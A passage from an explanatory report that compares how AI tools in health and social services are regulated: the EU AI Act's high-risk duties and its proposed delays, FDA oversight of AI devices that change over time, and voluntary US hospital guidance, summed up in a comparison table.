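The EU's AI Act classes some systems in health and social services as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, those used for emergency triage, and many medical devices. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. These duties may not apply to a scribe that only drafts notes.

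The Act took effect in August 2024, and its bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Organisations need to check the current text for the date that applies to their tool. In the meantime they have to comply with data protection law, as the Swedish inspection showed.

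In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates manufacturers of medical devices. Clinical Leader (2026) describes the FDA's plan for AI devices that change over time, which emphasises transparency and tracking real-world performance. FDA guidance also lets a manufacturer seek approval in advance for specified updates. But many administrative tools are not medical devices, and Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found few surveillance plans even among AI devices.

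The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance is voluntary, although Censinet says in one passage that it "mandate[s]" continuous validation. Hospitals can also voluntarily report errors to ECRI's network.

| Rule or proposal | Health care | Social services |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection and equality law | Binding | Binding |
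| MHRA device rules | Binding for tools that count as devices | A note-taking scribe usually falls outside them |
| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance | Professional standards for imaging | Does not apply |
| National Commission's recommendations | Proposals only | Not aimed at councils |
| EU AI Act, within the EU | Binding for high-risk uses once the duties start | The same, including decisions on benefits |
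| FDA device rules | Binding on manufacturers | Do not cover ordinary casework tools |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Does not apply |
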